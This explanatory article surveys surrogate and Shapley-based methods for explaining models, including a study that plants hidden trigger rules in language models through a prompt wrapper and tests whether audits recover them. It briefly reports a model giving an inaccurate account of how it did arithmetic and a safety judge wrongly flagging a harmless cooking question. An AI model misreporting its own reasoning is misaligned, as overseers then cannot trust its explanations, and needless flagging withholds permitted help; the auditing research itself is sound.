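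SHARQ does separate them. In hundredths of a point, its formula gives −0.53 for "unmarried" and 4.67 for both "age 31–44" and "income under $50,000", which form a strong rule by themselves. Ben-Efraim and colleagues report similar figures for these three (−0.6 and 4.6). But they report −0.05 for each of the other values, while the formula gives 0.53 for working hours and 3.45 for both the older age group and the higher income. The printed scores therefore make these values look nearly worthless, although the formula ranks two of them close to the top.

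SHARQ also departs from the standard Shapley value by ignoring groups that contain two values of the same attribute, such as two age ranges, because no rule could match them. The scores then no longer add up to the payoff of the full group, so they are useful for ranking but not as shares of a total.

Calculating the score directly would take hours for a single value in a large data set. SHARQ uses a faster algorithm that considers only groups that could affect an existing rule, and it takes 6.8 seconds on average. In a test on about 85,000 rules from the Adult data set, the highest-scoring values, including "male" and "husband", were common in the data and appeared in many of the strongest rules. The lowest-scoring values were rarer and appeared mostly in weak rules. SHARQ also combines the scores of a rule's values to find redundant rules.

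### RuleSHAP in epidemiology

Spadaccini and colleagues built their formula into RuleSHAP, a method for finding risk factors in health data. It fits a rule ensemble to observed outcomes, not to a black box's outputs, and estimates how certain each feature's effect is. Sovrano's RuleSHAP, which extracts rules from language models, is a separate method.

RuleSHAP modifies RuleFit, which generates rules and weights them using the same outcomes and so makes the rules look more reliable than they are. RuleSHAP instead fits a random forest and generates rules from artificial outcomes that scatter randomly around the forest's predictions. It also breaks up each path in a tree into every possible combination of its conditions, so that a simple rule is available whenever a longer one is unnecessary. It replaces the LASSO with a Bayesian regression that produces many plausible sets of weights. Computing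 the Shapley values for each set gives a range of values for every feature and every person.

RuleSHAP was tested on data from a health study of 21,570 people in Amsterdam, with four noise features added. In a model fitted to 10,000 people, all the noise features had scores near zero. In the same model, women's cholesterol differed most from men's above the age of 52, which fits the known effect of menopause. In simulations, RuleSHAP wrongly flagged noise features less often than two other Bayesian methods and detected more of the real effects. With small samples, however, it missed a feature whose effect was entirely curved.

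The scores describe associations, not causes. For instance, smoking appeared to lower blood pressure. Previous studies have found the same association, which may reflect errors in measuring smokers' blood pressure. The method is also slow, taking about six hours on a computing cluster for a data set of 1,000 people and almost five days for one of 5,000.

### The choice of background

SHAP scores depend on the cases with which the analyst compares the input. The refused applicant's scores change considerably with the background, although the model and the applicant stay the same:

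| Background | Average output | Income | Debt | No permanent job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% have a high income | 0.075 | 0.375 | −0.225 | −0.225 |
| 50% have a high income | 0.375 | 0.208 | −0.292 | −0.292 |
| Everyone has a high income | 0.75 | 0 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| Approved applicants only | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

In the first three rows, debt and employment are independent and evenly split. Income has the largest score in the first row and none in the last two.

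A defender of SHAP can reply that we use each background to answer a different question. The scores in the last row explain why this applicant was refused when others were approved, which is probably what the applicant wants to know. Because the background changes what the scores explain, there is good reason to report it along with them, and a company could choose the background that makes its model look best.

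The background can also produce unrealistic inputs. Suppose again that people are free of debt if and only if they have a permanent job. To score this applicant's debt, SHAP combines it with other people's employment, and so runs the model on applicants who have both debt and a permanent job. No such applicants exist, and the training data may have contained none, but the model's outputs for them still affect the scores.

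One remedy is to draw the missing features only from people who share the known ones, but this can give credit to features that the model ignores. For example, suppose a model approves applicants exactly when they have a high income and no debt. Half of applicants have a high income and half are in debt, independently. With the usual method, the refused applicant's missing job correctly scores 0. With only realistic combinations, it scores −1/6, the same as debt, because it carries the same information as debt in this population. An analyst must therefore choose between scores that rely on impossible cases and scores that can credit unused features.

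### Irrelevant features with high scores

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva object that SHAP can give high scores to features that are irrelevant to a decision. Their argument relies on abductive explanations, each of which is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the output whatever the other features are, much like an anchor with a precision of 1. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set.

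For the refused applicant, the only abductive explanation is "other debt and no permanent job". Income is irrelevant, since the model would refuse this applicant at any income. But income has a SHAP score of 5/24, and its score is the largest of the three with the background in which few people have high incomes.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for any number of yes/no inputs from four upwards, there are functions for which an irrelevant feature has the top score, even with a uniform background. Marques-Silva reports how often such problems occur among all 65,536 functions of four yes/no inputs:

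| Problem for at least one input | Share of functions |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature has a score of 0 | 11.90% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks all others | 1.90% |

Almost all functions have the mildest problem, and few have the worst. These shares give every possible function equal weight, but most of those functions are arbitrary patterns that a trained model is unlikely to resemble, so the shares don't show how often SHAP misleads people in practice.

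A two-feature example shows how a decisive feature can score 0. A model outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it outputs 1 − 6α if x₂ = 0 and 1 + 2α if x₂ = 1, where α is any number except 0. For the input (1, 1), x₁ alone guarantees the output. But x₁ contributes α if it is added first and −α if it is added second, so its score is 0, while x₂ scores α. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the objection to models whose output cannot change abruptly, so abrupt changes are not the cause.

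One defence of SHAP is that it and abductive explanations measure different kinds of importance. Huang and Marques-Silva answer in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) that they would be mystified if a score of 0 for a decisive feature had a meaning that didn't mislead people. The defence works better for the loan model than they allow. A score of 5/24 correctly reflects that a high income raises the average chance of approval, and misleads only someone who reads it as a reason for the refusal. The zero in the two-feature example is harder to defend, because it is the average of two opposite effects and hides both.

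### Corrected scores

The critics would keep Shapley values but change the payoff, so that a group of features gets 1 if its values guarantee the output and 0 otherwise. For the refused applicant, only groups that contain both the debt and the missing job get 1, so those two features score 1/2 each and income scores 0. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proves that under this payoff, a feature scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant.

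The correction has two drawbacks. It treats a group that guarantees the output in 99% of cases the same as one that has no effect, and it is harder to compute. The 2024 paper proves that computing it is NP-hard even for some Boolean circuits whose ordinary SHAP scores are easy to calculate, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that no efficient exact algorithm is known.

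The tool nuSHAP approximates the corrected scores. It treats a group of feature values as sufficient if every case in a sample with those values has the same output as the case being explained. This makes the calculation practical, but the scores again depend on the data. If the sample contains no applicants with both debt and a permanent job, but contains the other six kinds, debt alone appears to guarantee refusal, so debt scores 1 and the lack of a permanent job scores 0.

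*The Explanation Game* (2025) compared nuSHAP with SHAP on 50 cases from each of several data sets and found essentially no correlation between their scores. Marques-Silva's figures from 2026 are more varied. On a scale where 1 means the two tools rank the top features identically, average agreement ranged from 0.84 for an iris data set to 0.00 for images of handwritten digits. These comparisons show that the choice of payoff matters a great deal, but not which tool is more useful, since the two would disagree even if each measured its own quantity perfectly.

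### Predicting the effect of a change

A score may not predict what would happen if the feature changed, although people often read it that way. In 2024, Blair Bilodeau and colleagues published impossibility theorems that apply to any method whose scores are linear and add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, as SHAP scores do. The theorems show that, for sufficiently flexible types of model, such scores can be no better than random guessing for some questions about how the output responds to a change. This is a worst-case result, so the scores may still be informative for a particular model.

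The researchers recommend choosing the question first and then querying the model directly. For the refused applicant, three queries are enough, each changing one of the three features.

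## Recovering planted rules from language models

A rule can test the loan model's yes/no inputs directly, but a language model's inputs and outputs are text, which first has to be turned into values a rule can test. Treating the presence of each word as a yes/no input could miss tendencies that don't depend on particular words, such as writing less about obscure topics, and the replies would still need a measure. In *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Bias in LLMs?*, Sovrano (2025) converts both topics and replies into scores and extracts rules from the scores.

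Surrogates with equal fidelity can use different features, so fidelity alone does not show whether an extracted rule is correct. Sovrano therefore planted known rules in five language models and counted how many each extraction method recovered. The current results are in a 2026 revision, which has "behaviours" instead of "bias" in its title.

### Turning text into scores

Each prompt asks the model to explain a topic related to climate action, health or gender equality, such as air pollution or Zumba. The same model also rates each topic from 1 to 5 on 11 scales, based on how web texts portray it. The scales are conceptual density, technical difficulty, commonality, controversy, unambiguity, variation between regions, variation over time, interdisciplinarity, positivity, negativity and neutrality. These ratings, divided by 5, are the inputs to the rules.

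The outputs are seven measures of the reply. Length in characters, reading difficulty (the Gunning fog index), sentiment and subjectivity are measured without the audited model's judgement. For the other three, the model itself rates how far the reply overloads the reader with information, oversimplifies or frames the topic in a slanted way. The extraction method uses these scores and does not process the text.

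The extraction method can't distinguish two topics with the same 11 scores, even if the model treats them differently. Sovrano's first safeguard is a large sample, from 4,179 topics for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 10,544 for the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models. The second is a "correlation certificate", which reports the distance correlation between a topic score and a reply measure. Distance correlation runs from 0 to 1 and picks up curved relationships that an ordinary correlation can miss. If the distance correlation is weak, Sovrano treats rules connecting that score and measure as unreliable.

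A certificate shows that a score carries information about the replies, but not that the model uses anything like that score when it writes. A model may rate a topic as controversial when asked and still explain it at length for some unrelated reason. The ratings were fairly stable. When Sovrano reworded the rating prompts for 80 topics, the scores agreed exactly in 87.5% of comparisons and to within one point in 99.8%.

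### How RuleSHAP chooses rules

Sovrano's RuleSHAP builds on RuleFit, which turns the paths of boosted trees into rules and uses a LASSO penalty to keep a few of them. RuleSHAP adds SHAP scores to guide both which features the trees use and which rules the LASSO keeps.

**Scoring the features.** For each feature i, RuleSHAP adds the mean and standard deviation of the absolute SHAP scores over all cases, then divides this sum by its total over all features to get a weight ρᵢ. In the loan model, with the eight rows as background, the mean absolute score is 0.375 for income and 0.125 each for debt and employment, and the standard deviation is 0.098 for all three. The weights are therefore about 0.51 for income and 0.24 each for debt and employment.

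SHAP needs the model's output for invented combinations of features, but nobody can send a language model a bare list of 11 scores. For each invented combination, RuleSHAP finds the real topic with the closest scores and uses the model's reply to that topic, choosing at random among ties. Sovrano gives no bound on the resulting error.

At each level of a tree, RuleSHAP draws roughly one feature to split on, favoring features with larger SHAP-based weights. This weighting matters most for rules with several conditions. Suppose a trigger depends on two of the 11 features and a path has five splits. If every feature is equally likely to be drawn at each split, both relevant features appear on about 12% of paths. If each of the two has a quarter of the total weight, both appear on 56%. The gain depends on SHAP having identified the right features, since misleading weights would make the trees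 less likely to split on the trigger's features.

**Selecting the rules.** RuleSHAP then chooses the rules' coefficients w to minimise

½ Σₖ (vₖ − Σⱼ wⱼrⱼ(uₖ))² + α Σⱼ |wⱼ| / (ρ(rⱼ) + ε),

where uₖ holds the scores of topic k, vₖ is the measure of the reply, rⱼ is 1 when rule j applies and 0 otherwise, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The small number ε prevents division by zero. The quantity ρ(rⱼ) is the average weight of the features in the rule, so a rule built from important features pays a smaller penalty.

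Sovrano ranks the surviving rules by |wⱼ| and omits RuleFit's adjustment for support, which would move the rule for a rare trigger down the list.

ρ(rⱼ) is an average that depends only on which features the rule uses, whatever their thresholds. Despite the method's name, it is not a Shapley value of the rule, which would depend on what the rule adds to a payoff when it joins other rules. For the loan model, "A" has a weight of 0.51, "A and not B" 0.38, and every rule that uses all three features 0.33. "A and B and not C" and "A and B and C" therefore receive the same penalty, although only the first appears in the exact ensemble r(A) − r(A and B and not C).

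### The planted rules

The five models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two sizes of Llama 3.1, all from 2023 or 2024. Sovrano planted the rules with a wrapper, a small program that sits between the user and the model. It looks up the topic's scores, which the unmodified model has already supplied, and adds an instruction to the prompt if they meet a condition. There were three sets of instructions:

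1. Topics with a commonality of 4 or less get a one-sentence explanation, and the rest get several paragraphs.
2. Topics with a commonality of 2 or less and a positivity of at least 3 get several paragraphs. If positivity is at least 4, the model must also give the topic a subjective, negative slant.
3. The second set applies, and topics with an interdisciplinarity of 1, 3 or 5 also get convoluted wording.

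For instance, under the first set of rules, a model such as GPT-4o mini that rated a topic 2 for commonality would explain the topic in one sentence. Sovrano pairs each trigger with each reply measure it should affect, which gives 14 pairs per model and 70 in all.

An extracted rule counts as an exact match only if it has the right reply measure, the right topic scores and equivalent thresholds. Sovrano reports the mean reciprocal rank with a cutoff of 1, which is the share of pairs for which the top-ranked rule is an exact match. The average over the five models was 0.571 for RuleSHAP, 0.314 for RuleFit and 0 for decision trees. The table breaks down the results for RuleSHAP and RuleFit.

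| Type of trigger | Pairs in five models | RuleFit: correct top rule | RuleSHAP: correct top rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One condition | 15 | 6 (0.40) | 10 (0.67) |
| Several conditions together | 25 | 8 (0.32) | 18 (0.72) |
| Set with disconnected ranges | 30 | 8 (0.27) | 12 (0.40) |
| All | 70 | 22 (0.31) | 40 (0.57) |

RuleSHAP's advantage is largest for triggers that combine conditions, as expected from how it samples features. The last type is hard because a single threshold rule can pick out only one continuous range of a score, while 1, 3 and 5 are separate values. But the third set of instructions also contains the second, so some of its pairs are easier than their label implies. In GPT-4o, for example, the top rule for length under the third set was "commonality at most 0.5 and positivity above 0.5", which does not involve interdisciplinarity.

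Some of the planted rules may have affected the models' outputs too weakly to be recovered. Under the third set of rules, the distance correlation between interdisciplinarity and reading difficulty was 0.85 in one model but 0.06 in another. When a model barely follows an instruction, failure to recover the trigger is weak evidence that the extraction method is flawed.

Sovrano also tested RuleSHAP with parts switched off. Without either use of SHAP, the method found 13 of the 70 pairs at the first rank, fewer than ordinary RuleFit, which grows its trees with a different program. Adding only the weighted penalty still gave 13, adding only weighted sampling gave 33, and adding both gave 40. The penalty therefore helped only when the trees had already produced good candidates.

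### Equal agreement, unequal recovery

A rule can miss the exact trigger and still apply to nearly the same topics. To measure this, Sovrano compared the topics that satisfied the top rule with those that satisfied the planted trigger. The median Matthews correlation was 0.76 for RuleSHAP and 0.75 for RuleFit, although RuleSHAP ranked the exact rule first almost twice as often. Most of RuleSHAP's misses were close, with the right reply measure or direction but a wrong condition or threshold.

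The two methods were therefore about equally useful for predicting which topics will trigger a behaviour. Finding and removing the condition in the wrapper requires the exact rule, and an agreement score would not have shown which method to choose for that purpose.

The three reply measures that use model ratings are more doubtful, because the audited model rates its own replies. When Sovrano repeated the comparison without them, RuleSHAP still did at least as well as RuleFit for every model, but its lead was much smaller. On the 30 pairs with independent measures, RuleSHAP put the correct rule at the top for 22 and RuleFit for 17. On the 40 pairs with model ratings, the counts were 18 and 5. Most of RuleSHAP's overall advantage therefore comes from the measures that Sovrano treats as supplementary.

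RuleSHAP and RuleFit both produce long lists of rules. RuleSHAP extracted 7,757 rules across the five models, 12.4% fewer than RuleFit's 8,857. Even the model with the fewest had 943. Decision trees gave fewer rules than RuleSHAP for most models but never produced an exact match. An auditor could read only the top of any of these lists, so the ranking matters a great deal.

### Rules without planting

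RuleSHAP can also analyze a model's ordinary replies, where nobody knows the true rules. Unsurprisingly, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini wrote more positively about topics they had rated as positive. Other patterns differed between models. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and the smaller Llama model gave easier explanations of common topics, and GPT-4o mini and the Llama model gave harder explanations of controversial ones.

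To check that such rules were not accidents of the sample, Sovrano extracted them from some of the smaller Llama model's topics and tested them on the rest, using five random splits. The effects had the same direction on all of the unseen topics for rules about length, and on 96% of them for rules about reading difficulty, sentiment and subjectivity. This is good evidence that the regularities are stable, though the measure covers only the direction of an effect, not its size.

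Sovrano then used some of the rules to decide when to intervene. One rule linked subjective replies to topics that were dense, uncommon, negative and not very neutral. For the 173 topics that met these conditions, an added instruction to write objectively lowered average subjectivity from 0.53 to 0.15. For 225 topics covered by a rule about reading difficulty, an instruction to write simply lowered the fog index from 19.8 to 14.6.

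The interventions were useful for correcting replies on selected topics without affecting others, but they are weak evidence that the rules had identified causes. Asking for objective writing would probably make most replies less subjective, and the experiment didn't try the instruction on topics outside the rule. A stronger test would change one property of a topic, such as how common it is, while holding the rest fixed, but real topics rarely differ in only one property.

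### What the planted test establishes

Planting the rules gives the study a known answer, which most work on surrogates lacks. It also makes the task easier than auditing an unknown model, because the true cause is already an if-then rule in the wrapper program, and the extraction method receives the same scores that the rule tests. An unplanned behaviour might depend on a property that none of the 11 scales captures, or it might not follow any compact rule, as when a language model does arithmetic by combining many partial heuristics.

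The if-test also lies outside the network. Suppose a bank uses a language model to write its letters, and a wrapper adds "be brief" to the prompt whenever the applicant has a low income. An auditor who extracts the rule "if not A, the letter is short" has found a true and important fact about the bank's system. But the network may contain nothing that connects income with length, since it only received an instruction to be brief and followed it. The rule also doesn't explain how the network's internal steps lead from that instruction to a letter that ends early.

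Sovrano accepts this limit. The study excludes mechanisms in the weights and describes extracted rules as "audit hypotheses" that need targeted tests. For models with public weights, it proposes a mechanistic follow-up. Sovrano and colleagues attempted one by linking rules to activations inside the network.

### Words, concepts and documents as conditions

Sovrano's rules test topic scores. Rules in other methods test words, concepts or whole documents, and this choice determines what the rules can express.

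*From large language models to small logic programs* (Agiollo, Cavalcante Siebert et al., 2024) presents GELPE, a method that uses rules about words to explain BERT, an early language model, when it has been trained to classify texts. A local explanation method such as LIME first picks out the words that matter most for each class. GELPE then records which of these words occur in each text and which pairs of them occur close together. It uses these records to fit a CART decision tree to BERT's outputs, and converts the tree into an ordered list of rules. Some of its rules for spam comments on YouTube test for "subscribe" and for the misspelling "suscribe".

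The best list agreed with BERT on 94% of the YouTube comments, using 57 rules with about nine conditions each. On tweets about Hurricane Sandy, which BERT had classified by moral content, no list exceeded 63%. The moral content of a tweet often depends on how its words fit together, while spam has telltale words. Agiollo and colleagues caution that even when agreement is high, the rules may reach their answers in a profoundly different way from the language model.

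GloVE, which Gajcin and colleagues developed for language models that judge texts, uses concepts instead of words. Its local explanations have a "because" part and a "despite" part. For example, when one judge model wrongly flagged a question about cutting the heads off fish, the explanation was that it did so because of the distressing imagery and despite the culinary context. A separate language model proposes the concepts, and a check keeps only those that fit the words that most affected the verdict.

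The global rules that GloVE condenses from these explanations agreed with the judge model Granite Guardian on 71% to 98% of cases, depending on the data set. A user study with 18 participants found little benefit from using concepts in rules, although concepts should be easier to read than long lists of words. Participants who saw GloVE's rules predicted 60% of a judge's verdicts correctly, compared with 58% for those who saw GELPE's, a difference that was not statistically significant. With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate improvement.

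Documents are the simplest conditions for a rule, because an analyst can add or remove them at will. *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that retrieve documents and pass them to a language model with the user's question. A typical rule is "whenever document 2 is present, the model recommends an ineffective treatment". With three retrieved documents, four combinations include document 2, and the rule holds only if the model recommends an ineffective treatment for all four. The method therefore checks each rule by rerunning the model on changed inputs, instead of fitting a pattern to past replies.

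Ten documents allow 1,024 combinations, but many don't need to be checked. If the model fails to give the target answer with documents 1, 2 and 3 together, no rule that requires only some of these three can hold, because it would also apply to that combination. In tests with questions that each required facts from two documents, this shortcut reduced the number of runs for ten documents to about 250 or 500, depending on the type of rule.

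Rorseth and colleagues knew which two documents each question required, so they could compare the extracted rules with the expected ones. They tested GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 with five documents per question. The method found nearly all the expected rules about which documents guarantee a correct answer, but it also found many unexpected ones. Sometimes a supposedly irrelevant document contained the missing fact. Other times, the models ignored the instruction to rely on the documents and guessed correctly, probably from what they had learned in training. A rule such as "whenever document 1 is present, the answer is correct" could therefore pass every check even if the model didn't need document 1 to answer.

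## Does matching behaviour reveal the mechanism?

A surrogate can match a model's outputs closely without showing how the model works. Bastani and colleagues, however, write that a tree that approximates a black box well "mirrors the computation performed by the blackbox model". In their workshop paper, they describe their aim as interpreting a model's "overall reasoning process", but they also point out that their method is independent of the model's implementation, because it uses only inputs and outputs. These two statements are hard to reconcile, because a tree that would be the same for every implementation cannot show which one the model has.

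The workshop paper also makes a weaker claim, that a good tree reflects the model's statistical properties, such as how much its predictions depend on gender. High fidelity is reasonable evidence for this weaker claim, but the claim about computation needs a separate argument.

### Mechanisms and models that merely fit

*Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), by Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, gives the standard philosophical definition of a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to a finishing one. For example, one nerve cell signals to another by releasing molecules that cross a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the next cell. In the single-unit loan model, the entities are the three weights, the total and the threshold, and the activities are adding and comparing.

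In *When Mechanistic Models Explain* (2006), Craver contrasts models that explain with models that only "save the phenomena", or reproduce the observations. Ancient astronomers, for example, predicted the positions of the planets with epicycles, circles that move around other circles. *Learning from learning machines* (Pion-Tonachini, Bouchard et al., 2021) describes those predictions as excellent for their time but of little help in understanding why the world works as it does. Craver also separates "how-possibly" accounts, which describe how a system could work, from accounts of how it actually works. A surrogate with 100% fidelity is at best a how-possibly account. The three-line rule list could produce every decision of the loan model, but that doesn't show that the model uses those rules.

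For neural networks, mechanistic explanations usually take the form of circuits, which are subsets of a network's components and the causal connections between them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the aim as explaining how a model transforms and combines information across its layers. It also mentions older alternatives, such as a 1990s method for recurrent networks, which read their input one symbol at a time. Researchers sorted a network's internal activations into a small number of states and recorded how the network moved between them. This form of internal extraction described how the network worked as well as what it output.

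### The argument in four steps

The argument against reading a mechanism off a surrogate runs as follows:

1. A black-box surrogate depends on the model only through the model's answers.
2. Models that give the same answers therefore get the same surrogates and the same Shapley scores.
3. Models that give the same answers can work in different ways.
4. A surrogate therefore does not show which mechanism produced the answers.

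Black-box extraction by definition uses only a model's answers, so the argument does not apply to methods that read a network's weights or activations. The surrogate also depends on the analyst's choice of sample, size limit and tie-breaking rule. Two models with the same answers get the same surrogate only if the analyst makes the same choices for both, but those choices carry no information about the models' internals. "Answers" here covers everything the analyst records. If a lender's program returns a score with each decision, another program gives the same answers only if its scores match as well.

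The argument already assumes a perfect match, so higher fidelity does not weaken it. The surrogate may still be right. A bank may use the three-line list, but an analyst who sees only approvals and refusals cannot distinguish that bank from one that reaches the same decisions another way. The argument depends mainly on whether models that give the same answers can work differently.

### Three builds of the loan model

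A programmer could build the loan model in at least three ways. One program stores the eight outputs in a lookup table and returns the entry for each applicant. Another applies the three lines of the rule list in order. A third uses the weighted sum from the single-unit version and approves the loan when 2A − B + C is at least 2. All three give the same eight outputs, so they get the same trees, rule lists and SHAP scores, including the score of 5/24 for the refused applicant's high income.

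The differences appear when someone changes a part inside each program:

| Build | Internal change | Applicants whose output changes |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Reverse one entry | One, the applicant with that entry |
| Ordered tests | Skip the income test | Three with a low income |
| Ordered tests | Skip the test for debt without a permanent job | One, with a high income, debt and no permanent job |
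| Weighted sum | Add 1 to the total | Two, described below |

Adding 1 to the total changes the output for the two applicants whose total was exactly 1. One has a low income, no debt and a permanent job. The other has a high income, other debt and no permanent job. They differ in all three answers, and nothing in the lookup table or the rule list connects them, but they have the same total in the weighted sum, so the change affects both. Someone could get the same result by reversing two entries in the lookup table, but would have to pick those entries deliberately.

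The difference matters to anyone who plans to modify the model. Suppose the bank lowers the threshold from 2 to 1 to be slightly more lenient. It will then start approving both of these applicants. An analyst with a perfect rule list could not have predicted that, because the list contains no threshold.

Changing an input instead of an internal part would not reveal any difference between the three programs. If an applicant gets a permanent job, a different row of the table applies, and all three programs still give the same output.

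### Two networks that draw the same skull

Programmers can write different programs for the same task, but trained networks might tend to arrive at the same solution. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of networks that produce the same picture. Each network receives a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and returns a colour, so the finished picture shows the network's output for every input, as the eight-row table does for the loan model.

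One of the networks, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones should have offspring. The researchers trained a network with an equivalent structure and random starting weights to reproduce the skull. They used gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce errors. The two pictures look identical, but the networks produce them differently. The bred network represents the skull's left-right symmetry in its early layers and uses much the same information for both sides. The trained network shows no such symmetry until its output layer.

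Kumar and colleagues then varied individual weights, as one might add 1 to the loan model's total. In the bred network, one weight controlled the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink, and most changes left a recognisable skull. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture with no meaningful pattern. They selected the examples they printed, but also released the full set. They considered whether changing weights in combination might reveal order in the trained network, and found the same contrast when they changed many at once in random directions. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes a similar pair of networks that draw a butterfly.

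This is good evidence that real networks can match on every input and still respond differently to internal changes. But the networks are tiny, and one of each pair came from an unusual breeding process. The comparison does not show how much two networks trained in the ordinary way would differ.

### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition offers a closer test because researchers have trained many networks on it by standard methods. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a twelve-hour dial. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) concluded from the weights and activations of small transformers that the networks turn addition into rotation around a circle. They confirmed this with ablations, which remove part of the computation to see what changes.

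*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this method the clock and describes a second one, the pizza. Both methods start by placing the numbers around a circle. On a twelve-hour dial, for example, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°.

The clock algorithm adds the angles. The total is 390°, which is the same position as 30°, or 1 o'clock.

The pizza algorithm finds the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. For 10 and 3, this point is near the centre, in the direction of 15°. For 0 and 1, which have the same sum, it is further out in the same direction. For 5 and 8, it is on the opposite side, at 195°. All pairs that add up to 1 fall on one line through the centre, and every other sum has its own line. The network can therefore identify the sum from the line without adding the angles.

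To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate c a score and picks the highest. For numbers a and b, the scores on one circle are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)),

where w is the angle between consecutive numbers. Both formulas are highest when c is the correct sum. The extra factor in the pizza formula shrinks as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. On a twelve-hour dial, 1 and 7 are exactly opposite, so their midpoint is the centre, every candidate scores 0 and the algorithm fails. The networks in the study used 59 numbers, so no two were exactly opposite. They also combined several circles with different spacings, so that one circle could compensate for another's weak pairs.

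Zhong and colleagues compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention was fixed to give both numbers equal weight. On each of three circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%. The ordinary transformer behaved more like a clock. They report that both algorithms give perfect accuracy, so an analyst who collected the answers to all 3,481 pairs of numbers would fit the same surrogate to either network. Other solutions were also common, since only about a third of the one-layer networks in one set of experiments arranged the numbers in circles at all.

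In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later argued that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one strategy. The strategy resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only positive whole number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each group of neurons similarly narrows down the answer, and the groups together single it out. McCracken and colleagues compare the clock and the pizza to two programs that search a network of links in the same order but store their data differently.

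In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) analysed hundreds of networks and re-examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both published networks, the inputs to the relevant neurons formed the same flat disc, the shape the pizza algorithm predicts. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. The one design that differed receives the two numbers side by side instead of combining them first, and its neurons' inputs formed the surface of a doughnut. However, the disc is a flattened version of the doughnut, so they place all the networks in one family.

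These results weaken the best-known example of different mechanisms behind the same answers. They also show that whether two mechanisms count as the same depends on the level of detail. At a very abstract level, even the three builds of the loan model are the same, since each turns three answers into a decision according to the same table. A description that abstract covers only behaviour, so a surrogate that matched the behaviour perfectly would be correct by definition. At the level of parts and steps, the builds differ, because internal changes affect them differently. A claim that a surrogate mirrors a computation therefore needs to specify the level.

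An analyst's tools can also make similar mechanisms look different. Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use a messier method than those trained on addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to analysing them with a mathematical transform that suits addition but not multiplication. A more suitable transform shows that the networks multiply by adding exponents. For example, with numbers that wrap around at 11, 8 is 2³ and 5 is 2⁴, so their product is 2⁷, which is 7.

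### Arithmetic by many small rules

Large language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of learning to predict text, and they may not use anything like a textbook method. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on problems such as 226 − 68. They ran the model on one problem, replaced one component's activation with its value from a different problem, and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. They found a circuit that accounted for 96% of the model's performance when they replaced all activations outside it with their averages.

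Within the circuit, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5% of the layer, did most of the computation. Many responded to simple patterns. One was active for subtraction problems with results between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to a property of one of the two numbers, such as being even or falling within a certain range. A problem such as 226 − 68 fits several patterns. Each matching neuron slightly raises the score of the correct answer, 158, or passes on information that later neurons use, and their combined effect makes 158 the most likely output.

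The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one pattern. To test whether the patterns mattered, they switched off the neurons associated with each pattern in turn. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems that fitted the pattern, and by less on other problems. This partial drop is consistent with each answer depending on several patterns.

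The surrogate rule "subtract the second number from the first" would match every correct subtraction answer that Llama gives, and it would fit a pocket calculator equally well, but it would be wrong about how Llama gets its answers.

A model's own account of its method can be wrong in the same way. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some pathways estimated the size of the sum, while others determined that it ends in 5, and together they produced 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This description is another output, so it needs checking against the internal steps just as a surrogate does.

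Nikankin's results also give defenders of surrogates a good reply. If a network works by adding up the effects of many simple patterns, it resembles a rule ensemble, so a RuleFit surrogate may be closer to the mechanism than a neat formula would be. But the resemblance is only in form. Two ensembles with different rules reproduce the loan model exactly, so its outputs cannot show which, if either, a program uses. Researchers had to examine and switch off neurons to find out which patterns Llama relied on. They also defined the patterns themselves, so another team might have divided the neurons differently.

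### What behaviour can rule out

The loan model's outputs rule out many mechanisms but leave many others possible. Two applicants with a high income and no permanent job get different decisions if only one has other debt, so any correct account of the mechanism must give debt a role. A perfect surrogate summarises all such constraints, which is useful to someone who later examines the model's internals.

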